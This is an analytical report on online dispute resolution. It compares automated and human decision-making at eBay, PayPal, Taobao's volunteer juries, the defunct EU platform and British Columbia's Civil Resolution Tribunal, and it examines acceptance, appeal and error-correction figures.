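# Mixing algorithmic and human decision-makers: evidence from online dispute resolution

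## What online dispute resolution is and where people and software decide

Online dispute resolution (ODR) means settling a dispute through an online system, from filing a complaint to negotiation, mediation or a decision. Marketplaces use it for disputes over purchases, courts and tribunals use it for small claims and traffic penalties, and some arbitrations now use it too. The division of work between people and software varies a good deal between systems, and often between stages of a case.

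A buyer might pay 60 dollars on an online marketplace for headphones that never arrive. The sum is too small to justify hiring a lawyer and probably too small to justify an afternoon in court, so the buyer fills in a complaint form. The complaint then usually goes through a process close to the one at eBay and PayPal. Rule (2010), who directed online dispute resolution (ODR) at both companies, described the stages of that process in *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads* as diagnosis, direct negotiation, mediation and a binding evaluation.

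### One lost parcel, stage by stage

Diagnosis comes first and is usually automatic. The buyer answers questions about the order and the delivery date, and each answer determines the next question. According to Rule, this stage is meant to give buyers and sellers key information and set reasonable expectations. In the headphones case, that information may end the dispute before the buyer and seller argue, for example if the carrier lists the parcel at a customs depot with delivery due on Friday and the buyer waits.

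If the parcel is really lost, buyer and seller negotiate directly, by exchanging messages or choosing from a menu (full refund, partial refund, replacement). If the seller has a postal receipt and refuses to pay, the dispute can move to facilitation, or mediation, in which an impartial third party joins the discussion and helps the two sides find terms but cannot impose them.

A decision is fundamentally different because it binds people who have not agreed to it. Making such a decision is called adjudication. Rule's "evaluation" is one form of it, in which a neutral third party hears both sides and then decides. A seller who never answers the complaint will normally lose by default.

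Evaluation is the last stage in Rule's list, but many other systems add an appeal. These systems differ in who hears the appeal, how long the loser has to file it, and whether the second decision-maker reviews the evidence afresh or only the first decision.

If the buyer wins, a marketplace that controls the payment can return the 60 dollars itself. A buyer who wins in a small-claims court may still have to collect the money. Arbitration, private adjudication that the parties have agreed to, ordinarily ends in an award that state authorities will enforce. But Beretta warns in *The Use of Technology in Dispute Resolution* that people often call procedures "online arbitration" when their outcomes are neither final nor binding.

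### From human mediators online to software at scale

Disputes like this one barely existed before the mid-1990s. The US National Science Foundation, which then managed the internet, banned commercial use of it until 1992, according to *ODR*, a 2011 history by Katsh, one of the field's founders. In 1996 the National Center for Automated Information Research sponsored the first conference on ODR and funded three early projects, including the Virtual Magistrate and an online ombuds office at the University of Massachusetts. In the first experiments, human mediators used their ordinary skills over the network. Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh's *Digital Justice* (2014) calls this phase "Online ADR", after alternative dispute resolution, which covers mediation, arbitration and other alternatives to a trial. In 1999 eBay asked a center at the same university to mediate between buyers and sellers, and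 the pilot took on 200 disputes in two weeks, far more than anyone had handled online before. eBay then contracted the work out to a start-up, SquareTrade, and later took over the work itself. By 2010 it was reporting sixty million disputes a year, more than any staff of mediators could handle. The methods later moved from commerce to state and local courts, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Moves From E-Commerce to the Courts* (2019) presents Rule, by then at the court-software company Tyler Technologies, as one of the first people to take them there.

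That history has left the definition unsettled. Rule defines ODR as any use of information and communications technology that helps disputants find a resolution. Beretta would limit it to out-of-court procedures that run, at least in part, on platforms built for dispute resolution. The platform requirement is useful because it excludes two people arguing by ordinary e-mail. The out-of-court requirement is harder to defend, because it would exclude British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a public body for small claims and some other civil disputes, whose cases pass through much the same stages as the lost-parcel dispute.

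### Software as a tool and software as the third party

Mediators and arbitrators are usually called the "third party" to a dispute. In 2001 Katsh and Janet Rifkin called the technology the "fourth party" to emphasize that a platform structures what the others can do. The term caught on, but it covers everything from a chat window to an automated refund.

The legal scholar Ayelet Sela drew a more useful distinction, between *instrumental* and *principal* ODR. *Can Computers Be Fair?* (Sela, 2018) set out a framework for the role of technology in dispute resolution and used it to compare how fair people found software-powered and human-powered procedures. In Beretta's account of the framework, instrumental ODR gives the parties and any neutral third party a place to exchange information. It makes no decisions, and a person has to operate it. In principal ODR, the software performs the third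 party's own functions, such as clarifying what each side wants, identifying trade-offs and generating options. A passage from Sela quoted in Book's *Increasing the Use of Technology in Alternative Dispute Resolution* adds applying rules, routing cases and determining final outcomes.

Principal ODR includes both software that proposes an outcome and software that decides one. For example, a program can act as a mediator by proposing a 30-dollar refund that either side can refuse, or as a judge by ordering the seller to pay it.

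Book classifies eBay's system as principal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal as instrumental, and Juripax as a hybrid of the two. Juripax is a mediation platform that uses a branching questionnaire to prepare the case for a human mediator. The tribunal's label looks wrong for at least its first stage, the Solution Explorer, an automated questionnaire that diagnoses the problem and presents legal information and courses of action. Sela lists these as third-party functions. The distinction between principal and instrumental works better when applied to one stage at a time.

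A second classification, from Sela's *e-Nudging Justice* (2019), sorts ODR by how much technology changes the procedure. *Transposed* ODR moves an interaction online without otherwise changing it, as when a mediator talks to the headphone buyer by video. *Restructured* ODR simplifies and organizes the information, for instance with a form that requires the seller to enter a tracking number. *Automated* ODR assigns tasks to an algorithm. Most online courts combine several of these. At the Traffic Penalty Tribunal in England and Wales, an automated questionnaire helps motorists check whether they meet the requirements for an appeal, and both sides then file evidence on a shared dashboard. According to the tribunal's 2016 report, 76 percent of appeals involved only a written electronic decision, 16 percent had a telephone hearing and 8 percent had a hearing in person.

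### The kinds of software

Fixed rules are the oldest and simplest kind of automated decision-making. A programmer writes down conditions and their results, such as "if the seller shows no proof of delivery within ten days, refund the buyer." Anyone who can read the rules can work out why a case was decided as it was. A bad rule produces the same bad result every time, which makes it easy to find once somebody looks.

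Blind bidding settles disputes without assessing the facts. In Sela's description, which Book quotes, each side enters several sealed offers, typically three. The program compares them in turn and splits the difference if a pair is close enough. Suppose the headphone buyer would take 60 dollars, then 50, then 42, while the seller would pay 20, then 30, then 38, and the program settles any gap of 5 dollars or less. The first two pairs are 40 and 20 dollars apart, so the case stays open and neither side sees the other's figures. The third pair is 4 dollars apart, so the case settles at 40 dollars, whether or not the seller shipped the headphones. Book classifies this as automated arbitration, but it is closer to negotiation because the only inputs are the parties' own numbers. Cybersettle, an early blind-bidding company, began with insurance disputes and, according to Katsh, later handled pothole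 claims against New York City.

Statistical prediction uses the outcomes of earlier cases. A program with data on thousands of lost-parcel claims might put this buyer's chance of winning at 85 percent. The operator can show that figure to the parties to encourage a settlement, use it to decide which cases need a person, or treat every case above a threshold as decided. The figure is always an estimate of how past decision-makers would have ruled, so if they trusted postal receipts too readily, the prediction will repeat their mistake.

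Language models, the newest of these tools, can read free text and images, such as the buyer's complaint, the seller's reply and a photograph of the receipt. They can then summarize the evidence or draft a full decision with reasons. *The Vanishing Third Party* (2025) discusses them among the technologies likely to change both court proceedings and ADR fundamentally, and raises concerns about bias and a lack of transparency. Ordinary errors can also be hard for a reviewer to spot. If the model misreads the date on the receipt, its draft will give fluent, orderly reasons based on the wrong date, and the reviewer will find the mistake only by checking the receipt.

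### Four ways to divide the work

To judge oversight in online dispute resolution, it helps to ask who can change an outcome and at what point. A New Zealand government report, MBIE (2018), separates "hybrid" systems, which use both people and technology, from standalone systems, which rely entirely on software. That distinction is too coarse for this purpose, because the hybrid category includes both a system with a judge in every case and one with a single overworked complaints clerk.

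| Arrangement | Who can change the outcome | When |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides and a person hears escalations | A staff member or outside neutral, if a party complains | After the decision, until the deadline for complaints |
| Software prepares and a person decides | The parties, by settling; failing that, the judge, tribunal member or arbitrator | Before any decision exists |
| Software drafts and a person signs | The signer | Between draft and signature; afterwards only a court or appeal body |
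| A crowd of users votes | The voters jointly, and the operator if the rules reserve an override | Until voting closes, or in a second vote if the rules allow one |

When software decides a dispute, the losing party has to seek human review. No staff member looks at the dispute over the headphones unless the buyer pursues it, so staff can correct only the errors that a party notices and thinks worth contesting for 60 dollars.

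Leaving the decision to a person is probably much safer than leaving it to software in the cases that reach an adjudicator. At the Civil Resolution Tribunal, as Sela described it in 2019, parties went from the Solution Explorer to negotiation, then to a staff mediator, and only then to a tribunal member. But designers of online courts expect most cases to end earlier, on terms that the litigants write themselves. No adjudicator sees those cases, and the layout of the forms may have influenced the terms. Sela quotes the law professor David Larson, who asked how designers choose the options on the screen and what considerations lie behind a default choice. If "partial refund" is already ticked on the form, some buyers who would have won 60 dollars will settle for 30.

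A signer, by contrast, handles every case, but with a short deadline and a persuasive draft may sign without examining it. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. ODR already has people signing off on proposals written by others. On Matterhorn, a platform that courts in several US states use, a judge reviews the recommendation of a city attorney or prosecutor in civil infractions before it goes to the litigant. There, though, the recommendation comes from a human official who can answer questions about it.

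Crowd voting is the form of online dispute resolution least like a court. Rule's 2010 talk already included a "Community Court", and Sela's *The effect of online technologies on dispute resolution system design* (2017) discusses crowd-sourced "cyber-juries" among the field's trends. Some of these votes are non-binding opinion polls. Others are enforced automatically, so the money moves when voting closes and no individual has the authority to move it back unless the designers have provided for an appeal.

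### Acceptance, appeals, fairness and correction

Operators and researchers judge all these systems by acceptance, appeals, procedural justice and error correction. An *acceptance rate* is the share of parties who agree to something, and the reader needs to know what they agreed to. Agreeing to use a procedure is different from agreeing with its outcome, and saying nothing is different from both. An *appeal rate* is the share of decisions that a party challenges, and a *reversal rate* is the share of challenged decisions that the reviewer changes. *Procedural justice* is how fair people judge a procedure to be, apart from whether they won, and researchers measure it by asking them. The *catch rate* measures error correction as the share of an algorithm's wrong outputs that a human reviewer corrects.

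The catch rate is the only measure that requires knowing the right answer, which is probably why operators seldom report it. Sela found in 2019 that the few empirical studies of ODR design mostly measured what users thought of a procedure rather than what they chose and did in it. A European research project on automated dispute resolution, described in CORDIS's *Smart computers as judges*, treats perceived fairness and just outcomes as separate subjects that each need their own theory.

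A hypothetical example shows how widely these measures can diverge. Software decides 1,000 lost-parcel claims and gets 100 wrong. Appealing requires a phone call during office hours, and 20 losing parties appeal. A staff member reverses 10 of those decisions, all of which were wrong. The operator can report an appeal rate of 2 percent and, by counting every unchallenged decision as accepted, an acceptance rate of 98 percent. Users may well say in a survey that they are satisfied, since 900 claims were decided correctly. Yet the catch rate is 10 percent, and 90 wrong decisions stand. The operator then puts an appeal button under each decision. Now 120 people appeal, and staff correct 60 errors. The appeal rate rises sixfold and acceptance drops to 88 percent, while the reversal rate stays at 50 percent. The number of wrong decisions left standing falls from 90 to 40.

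## Letting software settle routine purchase disputes

By 2014 eBay's resolution centre had settled more disputes over a longer period than any other private online system, according to *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* (Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel, 2014). Colin Rule, who co-wrote the paper, built the system. Most public knowledge of it comes from him and from eBay's and PayPal's customer help pages, so outsiders know its steps well but know much less about its results.

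### From the complaint form to the refund

While the headphone buyer is only worried about the parcel, eBay can reply with the average delivery time from the seller's area, as Rule explained in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (2017). If the parcel still does not come, the buyer opens a claim form and picks the problem from a list. Because the data showed that an angry first message usually set the tone for the whole exchange, Rule's team gave buyers no free-text box, and the software composed their first message from the options they ticked. The seller, who had the money and wanted to avoid bad feedback, got the first chance to write freely. This probably makes exchanges calmer, but a buyer whose problem is missing from the list cannot describe it at the start.

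The form also screens out claims. As Del Duca and colleagues describe it, eBay's guarantee in 2014 covered items that never arrived and items that did not match the listing. It excluded cases where the buyer had changed their mind or forwarded the parcel to another address. A successful buyer got back only the price and the original shipping. If a faulty phone battery set fire to the buyer's house, eBay would refund the phone but not cover the damage to the house. That limit makes automation much easier, because the program never has to value a loss.

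Next, the buyer suggests a remedy, and the seller has three business days to resolve the problem. After that, either side can ask eBay to step in, and eBay aims to answer within 48 hours. If the buyer wins, eBay pays the refund, seeks the money from the seller and records that the case closed without the seller resolving it, which can damage the seller's standing on the site. Even a seller with a decent defence therefore has a reason to refund 60 dollars before eBay decides the case.

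PayPal's procedure has different deadlines. According to PayPal's *How long does it take to resolve a dispute or claim?*, a dispute closes automatically and permanently after 20 days unless a party escalates it to a claim. Once the buyer escalates, the seller has about 10 days to prove delivery, according to PayPal's *Additional information about your claim*, and will probably lose by default if they don't respond. Either party can therefore lose by missing a deadline, without anyone finding out where the item is.

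eBay's *Help a buyer with an item they didn’t receive* entitles the buyer of a missing parcel to a refund unless the seller can provide tracking information that shows delivery. The tracking record must include a status of "delivered", a date and the recipient's address. eBay also requires a signature for some items, depending on their cost.

*E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction* (Tsurel, Doron and colleagues, 2020), a study with several co-authors at eBay, describes a real example. A seller told a buyer that the parcel was late, might be at customs, and would need another week. The tracking number showed no movement and the buyer had not confirmed receipt, so the software decided in the buyer's favor without involving staff.

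The loser of a dispute can appeal to eBay within 30 days by providing new information. Outside review may be hard to get after that. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5849186*, a British seller complained about a marketplace's handling of a trailer sale, but the ombudsman declined to examine any of the marketplace's actions because the marketplace was not a regulated business.

### What a rule can decide

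In 2015 eBay confirmed that computers were deciding some disputes in the UK. ChannelX's *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes* lists the kinds of fact that suit an algorithm: the buyer has not paid, the seller has no record of sending the item, or there is no tracking. eBay added that a customer service agent would reach the same outcome as the algorithm because both follow the same decision-making process.

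eBay meant this as reassurance. It also means that human review of such a case can catch a malfunction in the software but cannot catch a bad rule. ChannelX made much the same point, that a person without discretion is little better than a machine. Agents at eBay do seem to have some discretion, but Tsurel and colleagues found that they work through a decision tree in which some branches dictate the result. Each case goes to one agent, and an agent can resolve only a handful an hour.

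Even the "black and white" facts leave some doubt. If there is no tracking record, the seller cannot prove delivery, but the parcel may still have arrived. The rule reasonably puts this risk on the seller because the seller chose the shipping method. A "delivered" scan also does not show whether the headphones were in the box.

Some facts make the rule inapplicable. In another case from the eBay study, a buyer claimed an item had not arrived but admitted in the messages to typing an incomplete address. A program that checked only for proof of delivery would have refunded the buyer, but the agent read the messages and decided in the seller's favor.

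Claims that an item is "not as described" depend much more on this kind of reading. One buyer bought a bag listed as large and complained that shops called the same size medium. The agent found exact measurements in the listing and decided for the seller. Another buyer paid $142.99 for a BlackBerry phone, reported receiving an empty box and sent pictures of it. The agent refused the refund as a fraud risk after discovering that the buyer had eight similar cases open, which neither the transaction nor the pictures would have revealed.

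Statistical prediction can take in more of this material than a fixed rule can. Tsurel and colleagues trained several models on 72,023 disputes in which an agent had actively ruled for one side, leaving out settlements and defaults. The models had 937 pieces of information to work with, including account histories and the text of messages. The best one matched the agent's ruling in 86 percent of cases, against 60 percent for always guessing that the seller wins. It did worse where a party had appealed: its accuracy was 96 percent in cases with no appeal, 88 percent with one and 80 percent with two. (Those figures cover nearly all the cases and average over 90 percent, so they do not fit the overall 86 percent. The downward trend is more useful than the levels.)

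The model's 86 percent match with agents also doesn't measure how often it was correct, since the agents' own mistakes count as right answers. Its strongest single predictor was which party had escalated the dispute first, which may help to sort cases but would be a poor reason to give a buyer for refusing a refund. The study proposed the model as an aid to agents, who would keep the final decision.

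### Where "60 million" and "90 percent" come from

In Washington on 1 November 2010, Rule showed a slide with the two most quoted figures about eBay's system: more than 60 million disputes a year, with 90 percent "resolved entirely by software". The slide doesn't say what year the data are from or define "disputes" or "resolved entirely by software".

Later writers changed the wording. Legal IT Insider's *Susskind poster child Modria gains profile in the US* credits the figures to Modria, the company Rule co-founded in 2011 to sell similar systems, and says automation solves 90 percent of the disputes. PYMNTS's *A People's Court For Cyber Disputes* says the 90 percent are "handled without the involvement of a human".

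The figure of 60 million disputes has hardly changed either. Del Duca and colleagues gave it as current in 2014, but also reported that disputes were growing steadily and transaction volume was rising by about 13 percent a year. At that rate, 60 million disputes in 2010 would have become about 98 million by 2014. Tsurel and colleagues still used the figure in 2020, citing Rule.

In a 2017 article, Rule adds that only about 1 percent of eBay purchases lead to a problem. Sixty million disputes would then imply six billion purchases a year. Rule also puts annual sales at a little over 80 billion dollars, so the average purchase would cost about 13 dollars, which is hard to reconcile with an average dispute of 100 dollars. At least one of these figures probably measures something different from the others.

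A large share of the 60 million disputes involve auction winners who do not pay, rather than lost or faulty goods. The seller can report an "unpaid item" to recover the fee that eBay charged for the sale, usually 1 or 2 percent of the price. The bidder gets a notice and can pay, show that they have already paid, or ask to cancel. If the bidder does not answer, or the seller is not satisfied, the seller can impose a "strike", and too many strikes in a short period suspend the bidder's account.

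Del Duca and colleagues put these cases at tens of millions a year, which would be at least a third of the total. Software runs the whole procedure, including most appeals. eBay automatically grants every bidder's first appeal, without telling bidders that approval is automatic, and a person reviews only later appeals. According to Rule, 98 percent of appeals are first appeals. Staff intervene tens of thousands of times a year according to the 2014 article, but a few thousand times according to Rule's 2017 article.

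"Handled" therefore covers a bidder who pays after a reminder, a seller who gets a dollar back, a buyer and seller who agree on a refund by message, and a claim that a program decides using tracking data. It may also cover complaints that people abandoned. Since the buyers and sellers who bargain on the site are human, "without a human" must mean without staff. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Evolution of ODR*, Katsh, whose center ran eBay's 1999 pilot, guesses that those first 200 disputes took more human effort than the 60 million take now.

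None of this measures whether buyers and sellers accepted the outcomes or whether the outcomes were correct. A buyer who lets a PayPal dispute lapse on day 20 has not agreed to anything, and neither has a seller who loses by default. Nobody in these accounts compared the outcomes with what had happened to the goods. Even the appeals provide little information, because a system that grants all first appeals will reverse correct decisions along with wrong ones.

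The share of cases resolved without staff also falls sharply when only contested claims are counted. Tsurel and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people resolved most disputes, because hard-coded rules could not handle complicated cases. They were probably counting disputes that needed a decision, while Rule counted everything users filed. Ten percent of 60 million is still six million cases, which would take about 600 full-time staff if each decided five an hour.

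### Do people keep buying after a dispute?

Rule distrusted satisfaction surveys because only winners reported being satisfied, and the company could raise its scores for a while by paying more claims. Rule's *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* (2012) instead reported a study of what buyers did.

The company's analysts took many hundreds of thousands of accounts active in one month and separated the buyers who filed a dispute that month from those who did not. For each buyer, they divided spending in the three months afterwards by spending in the three months before, so a ratio of 100 percent means no change.

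Buyers who filed no dispute had a ratio of about 108 percent, and buyers who filed one had about 114 percent. The ratio was highest, at about 117 percent, for those who reached an agreement with the seller, compared with 114 percent for those who won a refund by decision. Buyers who lost increased their spending less than winners did, but more than buyers with no dispute. Only buyers whose cases lasted more than six weeks had a lower ratio than buyers with no dispute, and they made up less than 1 percent of the accounts. Rule concluded that going through the process builds trust, and that buyers would rather lose quickly than wait.

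Rule had run the system under study and by 2012 was selling dispute resolution software as Modria's chief executive. The study's design is a bigger problem than this conflict of interest. Rule calls it a "backward-looking A/B test", but an A/B test assigns users at random, and here buyers chose whether to file. People who bother to file a claim may already be more committed to the site. First-time filers may also be more likely to be new customers, whose spending is growing anyway, which would explain why the effect was strongest for first disputes. A buyer who gets a refund may simply buy the same item again. Cases that last six weeks are probably harder and more bitter than the rest, so the delay may not be what drove those buyers away.

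Tsurel and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They followed 532,552 eBay buyers for seven weeks before and seven weeks after a single dispute, and counted their purchases rather than the dollars they spent. Winners' purchases fell to 86 percent of their earlier level and losers' to 82 percent. Nine percent of winners and 12 percent of losers bought nothing in the seven weeks after the dispute.

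That study is limited too, because it had no comparison group of buyers without disputes. Buyers had been unusually active just before their disputes, as one would expect when each purchase is another chance for something to go wrong, and their buying would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. The only finding the two studies share is that buyers who lose a dispute buy less afterwards than those who win. Rule's claim that a dispute makes customers more loyal is unproven, and an operator should not use it to justify an automated procedure.

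### Juries of users and panels of specialists

A marketplace can use volunteers as well as paid staff to decide disputes. In 2012 Alibaba set up a public jury for its Chinese marketplaces, including Taobao, whose volunteer members vote for the buyer or the seller. By the end of 2018 more than 1.7 million users had voted on 16 million cases, according to *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, by Kwan, Yang and Zhang. Many of those cases concerned matters such as abusive reviews. The study examined the 618,329 transaction disputes that juries decided between June 2016 and February 2018.

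Taobao's jurors needed a year's membership and a good credit record, and had to pass an exam. The system assigned them cases at random, without the parties' names, and they voted independently. For most of the period a side needed 16 votes to win, so a panel had between 16 and 31 members. From August 2017 until January 2018, seven votes were enough. With the lower threshold, the median case took 73 minutes, compared with three or four days when Taobao's own staff handled disputes. If the buyer won, Taobao enforced the result by freezing the payment or taking money from the seller's deposit.

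Sellers complained that the juries favoured buyers, since about 80 percent of jurors were buyers. Kwan and colleagues tested this by comparing jurors who had voted on the same case. Jurors who were sellers were about 4 percentage points more likely than buyers to vote for the seller, or roughly 10 percent in relative terms. The gap was as wide as 23 points among jurors with no experience, and it almost disappeared once jurors had a typical amount.

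But the median juror decided three cases, while the most active 1 percent cast more than 70 percent of the votes. This reliance on a small group of experienced volunteers seems to have limited the bias. Kwan and colleagues estimated that the bias changed the result in no more than 2 percent of cases, which could still be about 12,000 disputes in this sample. In their simulations, going from seven votes to 16 helped only a little, because larger panels included more beginners. Sending close cases to experienced jurors and clear ones to beginners cut the effect of the bias by 40 percent or more.

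The study measured one bias but not accuracy, because there was no independent record of who was right. Appeal rates are a poor substitute. Fewer than 100 of the more than 600,000 Taobao cases were marked as appealed, a rate below 0.02 percent, while about 20 percent of disputes in the eBay sample, where agents made the decisions, had at least one appeal. Taobao's juries are very unlikely to have been a thousand times better than eBay's agents, particularly since a third of the jurors in the median case voted for the losing side. More likely, people did not know how to appeal, did not think it worthwhile, or appealed in ways the data did not capture.

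Taobao's main site was using juries of this kind widely by 2020. Sixth Tone reports that Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, now uses them frequently, with 17 volunteers on each jury. Kwan and colleagues' bias figures come from Taobao and may not apply to Xianyu, because used goods probably cause more arguments about condition and many of Xianyu's users both buy and sell.

eBay tried user juries earlier and on a smaller range of disputes. Its Community Court, which began in India in 2008, let users judge whether feedback was fair. Dimov (2017), in *Crowdsourced online dispute resolution*, describes its safeguards, which included random allocation of cases and anonymous jurors. The system also excluded jurors who had a connection with the seller.

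eBay used paid specialists to judge complaints about feedback on car sales. Car dealers had complained in 2005 that buyers were threatening bad reviews to get extras, and one such review could cost a dealer more than a thousand dollars in lost sales. eBay assigned complaints in rotation to three outside organisations, so that complainants could not choose a sympathetic one. An evaluator who knew about car repair judged each complaint against four written grounds for upholding it, such as clear evidence that the comment was factually wrong. If the complaint succeeded, the comment stayed visible with a note but no longer counted towards the seller's score. Filing cost 130 dollars, which is reasonable when a dealer's reputation is at stake but too much for a dispute over a pair of headphones. Rule published no caseload or success rate for the panels.

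### The European platform that traders could ignore

The European Union's platform for online disputes, which opened in 2016 and closed on 20 July 2025, shows how much of eBay's success depends on controlling the money. A consumer could file a complaint against any online trader in the EU. The platform passed it on, and if both sides agreed on an out-of-court body, that body took the case. The platform could not hold or return a payment, or make a trader take part.

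In its first report on the platform, in December 2017, the European Commission counted more than 24,000 complaints in the first year. About 85 percent closed automatically after 30 days because the parties had not agreed on a dispute resolution body. In its 2023 proposal to shut the platform, the Commission said traders replied positively to 2 percent of complaints, or at most 200 a year across the EU. These figures understate the platform's effect because some traders settled privately with the customer after receiving a complaint. Even so, the platform hardly ever led to a decision. A new directive on consumer disputes followed its closure.

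The EU platform could have used the same software as eBay or PayPal to send notices and count the days. But a seller who ignores a 60-dollar dispute on eBay or PayPal will probably lose the money, while a trader who ignored one on the EU platform kept it.

### Language models and invented photographs

There is good evidence that marketplaces use language models close to the claims process, but little public evidence that the models decide claims. eBay's *User Privacy Notice* (2025) lists answering customers in chat, helping to respond to their queries and detecting fraud among the company's uses of AI. It does not list deciding claims under the guarantee, although the term "customer service" is broad enough that it could include this. eBay has also been working with OpenAI on agents for customers and support teams, according to Value Added Resource's *eBay Is Doubling Down On AI Investments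 For 2026*.

PayPal applied in March 2024 for a patent on software that recommends which evidence to submit in a dispute. The application was still under examination in April 2026, according to IP Author's *Machine Learning System for Automated Recommendations of Evidence During Dispute Resolution* (2026). Companies patent many things they never use, so the application is at most a sign of interest.

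Software that is meant only to help can in effect decide a dispute. If a chatbot wrongly tells the headphone buyer that the guarantee does not apply, the buyer may never file. The operator's statistics will then contain no claim, decision or appeal.

Image generators create a different problem, because "not as described" claims often rely on the buyer's photographs. WIRED reported in December 2025 that a customer of a Chinese live-crab seller had demanded a refund and sent videos of dead crabs. The seller noticed that the number of male crabs changed between videos and that one crab had an extra leg. The police concluded that the videos were fabricated and detained the buyer. One case cannot show how common such claims are. This seller knew crabs well, but an agent who decides several cases an hour about every kind of product will usually know less about the goods in dispute.

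A dispute about tracking data largely avoids this problem, since the record comes from the carrier. For other disputes, the agent in the BlackBerry case was right to check the buyer's history instead of relying on the picture. When eBay cannot tell whether an item matches the listing, it may also ask the buyer to send the item back. The seller can then inspect the item itself instead of a photograph, and the software can track the return parcel. Returns do not work for dead crabs, and for very cheap goods the postage may cost more than the refund.

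### Which cases software may settle alone

Software can most safely settle disputes that depend on one fact neither party controls. The evidence can be a payment processor's record or a carrier's scan, but not a seller's assurance or a buyer's photograph. The remedy should also need no judgment, as with a full refund or a cancelled sale. The table applies these tests to common disputes.

| Dispute | Software may settle it when | A person should take it when |
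|---|---|---|
| Unpaid auction bid | No payment has arrived and the only penalty is one strike, which the bidder can easily have removed | The next strike would suspend the account |
| Item not received | The carrier shows no delivery and the seller has had notice and time to reply | Someone mentions a wrong address or theft, or the buyer has made many similar claims |
| Return for a refund | Tracking shows that the item is back with the seller | The seller reports a damaged or different item |
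| Item not as described | Buyer and seller have agreed on a remedy | They disagree about the item |

The harm a wrong decision could do matters as well as how certain the decision is. A wrong decision in a 60-dollar dispute is tolerable if eBay can undo it the next week, but suspension can take away a professional buyer's livelihood, even when it follows automatically from a series of one-dollar disputes. The limit on what software may decide should therefore apply to the total consequences of a decision, not just the price of the item.

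Cases where the seller doesn't respond need a separate rule. Software can reasonably decide against a seller who has had clear notice and ten days to answer, because otherwise any trader could ignore complaints, as traders did on the EU platform. But the operator should record the result as a default and readily reopen the case if the seller was ill or never received the notice.

The claim form needs a place for facts that its designers did not foresee. The buyer with the incomplete address had put the decisive fact in a message, which a tracking rule would not check. If designers worry that a free-text box will lead buyers to open with anger, they can put it after the structured questions. A language model could scan the answers and messages for such facts and send the case to an agent, which is much safer than having the model decide the claim. The agent must then be free to depart from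 the rule. Under the arrangement that eBay described in 2015, the agent would apply the same rule, and the buyer would get the same answer two days later.

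## Keeping small-claims judgments with people while software handles intake

When a shop in British Columbia disputes a customer's claim, a member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, not a program, reads the evidence and writes a decision, which the courts will enforce. Most people who start with the tribunal's software never reach a member. The tribunal opened in 2016 and hears small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, strata (condominium) disputes of any size, and some claims about road accidents and intimate images.

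### Which steps the tribunal automates

Every claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal starts with the Solution Explorer, a guided questionnaire. The Legal Education Foundation describes it as an expert system that follows a decision tree and uses no artificial intelligence. Users stay anonymous and pay nothing at this stage. The tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* describes the remaining steps, and the table shows which parts are handled by software and which by people. Intimate-image claims skip the negotiation stage.

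| Step | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solution Explorer | Classifies the problem, gives legal information and template letters, supplies the right form | Vice chairs, who are senior members, approve the content in advance |
| Application | Collects the form | Staff check that the tribunal has power to hear the claim; a member rules if the applicant disagrees with them |
| Negotiation | Carries messages | The parties write their own terms |
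| Facilitation | Gives the parties online access | A case manager helps them agree; a member can turn the agreement into an order |
| Decision | Takes in evidence and arguments | A member decides, usually on the documents and sometimes after a video hearing |
| No response from the other side | Nothing that affects the result | A member makes a default decision if the applicant asks for one |

Only the first step produces advice that depends on what the user types. Having vice chairs approve that advice is a good safeguard because they know how members decide cases, but it does not guarantee that users will understand the questions.

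The members also have to deal with fake photographs. According to Law360 Canada, the tribunal bars parties from filing evidence that AI has created or altered. Members can therefore reject a fake, but they first have to recognize it.

### How the tribunal's cases end

Between April 2024 and March 2025, people used the Solution Explorer 35,146 times, and the tribunal received 8,806 claims, about one for every four uses. The tribunal sees this as a sign that many people resolved their disputes on their own. Some surely did, but others may have given up, gone to court, learned that the tribunal could not help, or used the Solution Explorer twice. Because people use it anonymously, these groups are very hard to tell apart.

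The tribunal closed 4,715 small claims that year:

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Settled or withdrawn | 2,196 | 47% |
| Decided on the merits | 1,081 | 23% |
| Default or non-compliance | 1,044 | 22% |
| Refused, before or after acceptance | 394 | 8% |

Counting claims as "settled or withdrawn" can overstate how many settled. A monthly report on the Civil Resolution Tribunal's website in August 2026 lists the two outcomes separately. Of the 548 small claims closed in the month it covers, applicants withdrew 232, and only 22 ended in a recorded agreement. The tribunal points out that many people withdraw because they have reached a private deal, but others may withdraw because they are tired of waiting. The settlement rate for that month could therefore be anywhere from 4 to 46 percent.

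The default figures matter more for judging human oversight. Members made 2,125 rulings on small claims in the year, and 49 percent of them were for default or non-compliance rather than on the merits. When a respondent has not answered, the member generally assumes the respondent is liable. A person decides every one of these cases, but in nearly half of them has heard little or nothing from one side.

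Respondents can ask the tribunal to cancel a default or non-compliance ruling. Across all claim types, it decided 83 such requests during the year and granted 73 (88 percent), generally because the respondent had never received the notice. Between April 2019 and March 2022, it granted 43 percent. But the tribunal made 1,097 of these rulings that year, about 13 for every request it decided. People who missed the first notice are also likely to miss the chance to reopen the case, so some mistaken defaults are probably never corrected.

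Defaults and non-compliance rulings fell from 39 percent of small claims in 2018/19 to 22 percent in 2024/25. The tribunal worked to get more respondents to answer during this period, but there is no comparison group to show how much of the fall its efforts caused. The share was back up to 35 percent in the 2026 monthly report, though a single month's figure could reflect staff clearing a batch of old files.

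Keeping judgment with people takes time and money. Small claims took 250 days on average, with a median of 198. For all claim types, the average rose from 150 days in 2022/23 to 277 in 2024/25. These figures exclude time on hold and cover only closed disputes, so a case still open after two years does not raise the average until it closes. The tribunal spent about 2,100 Canadian dollars per dispute, which is a lot for claims that cannot exceed 5,000.

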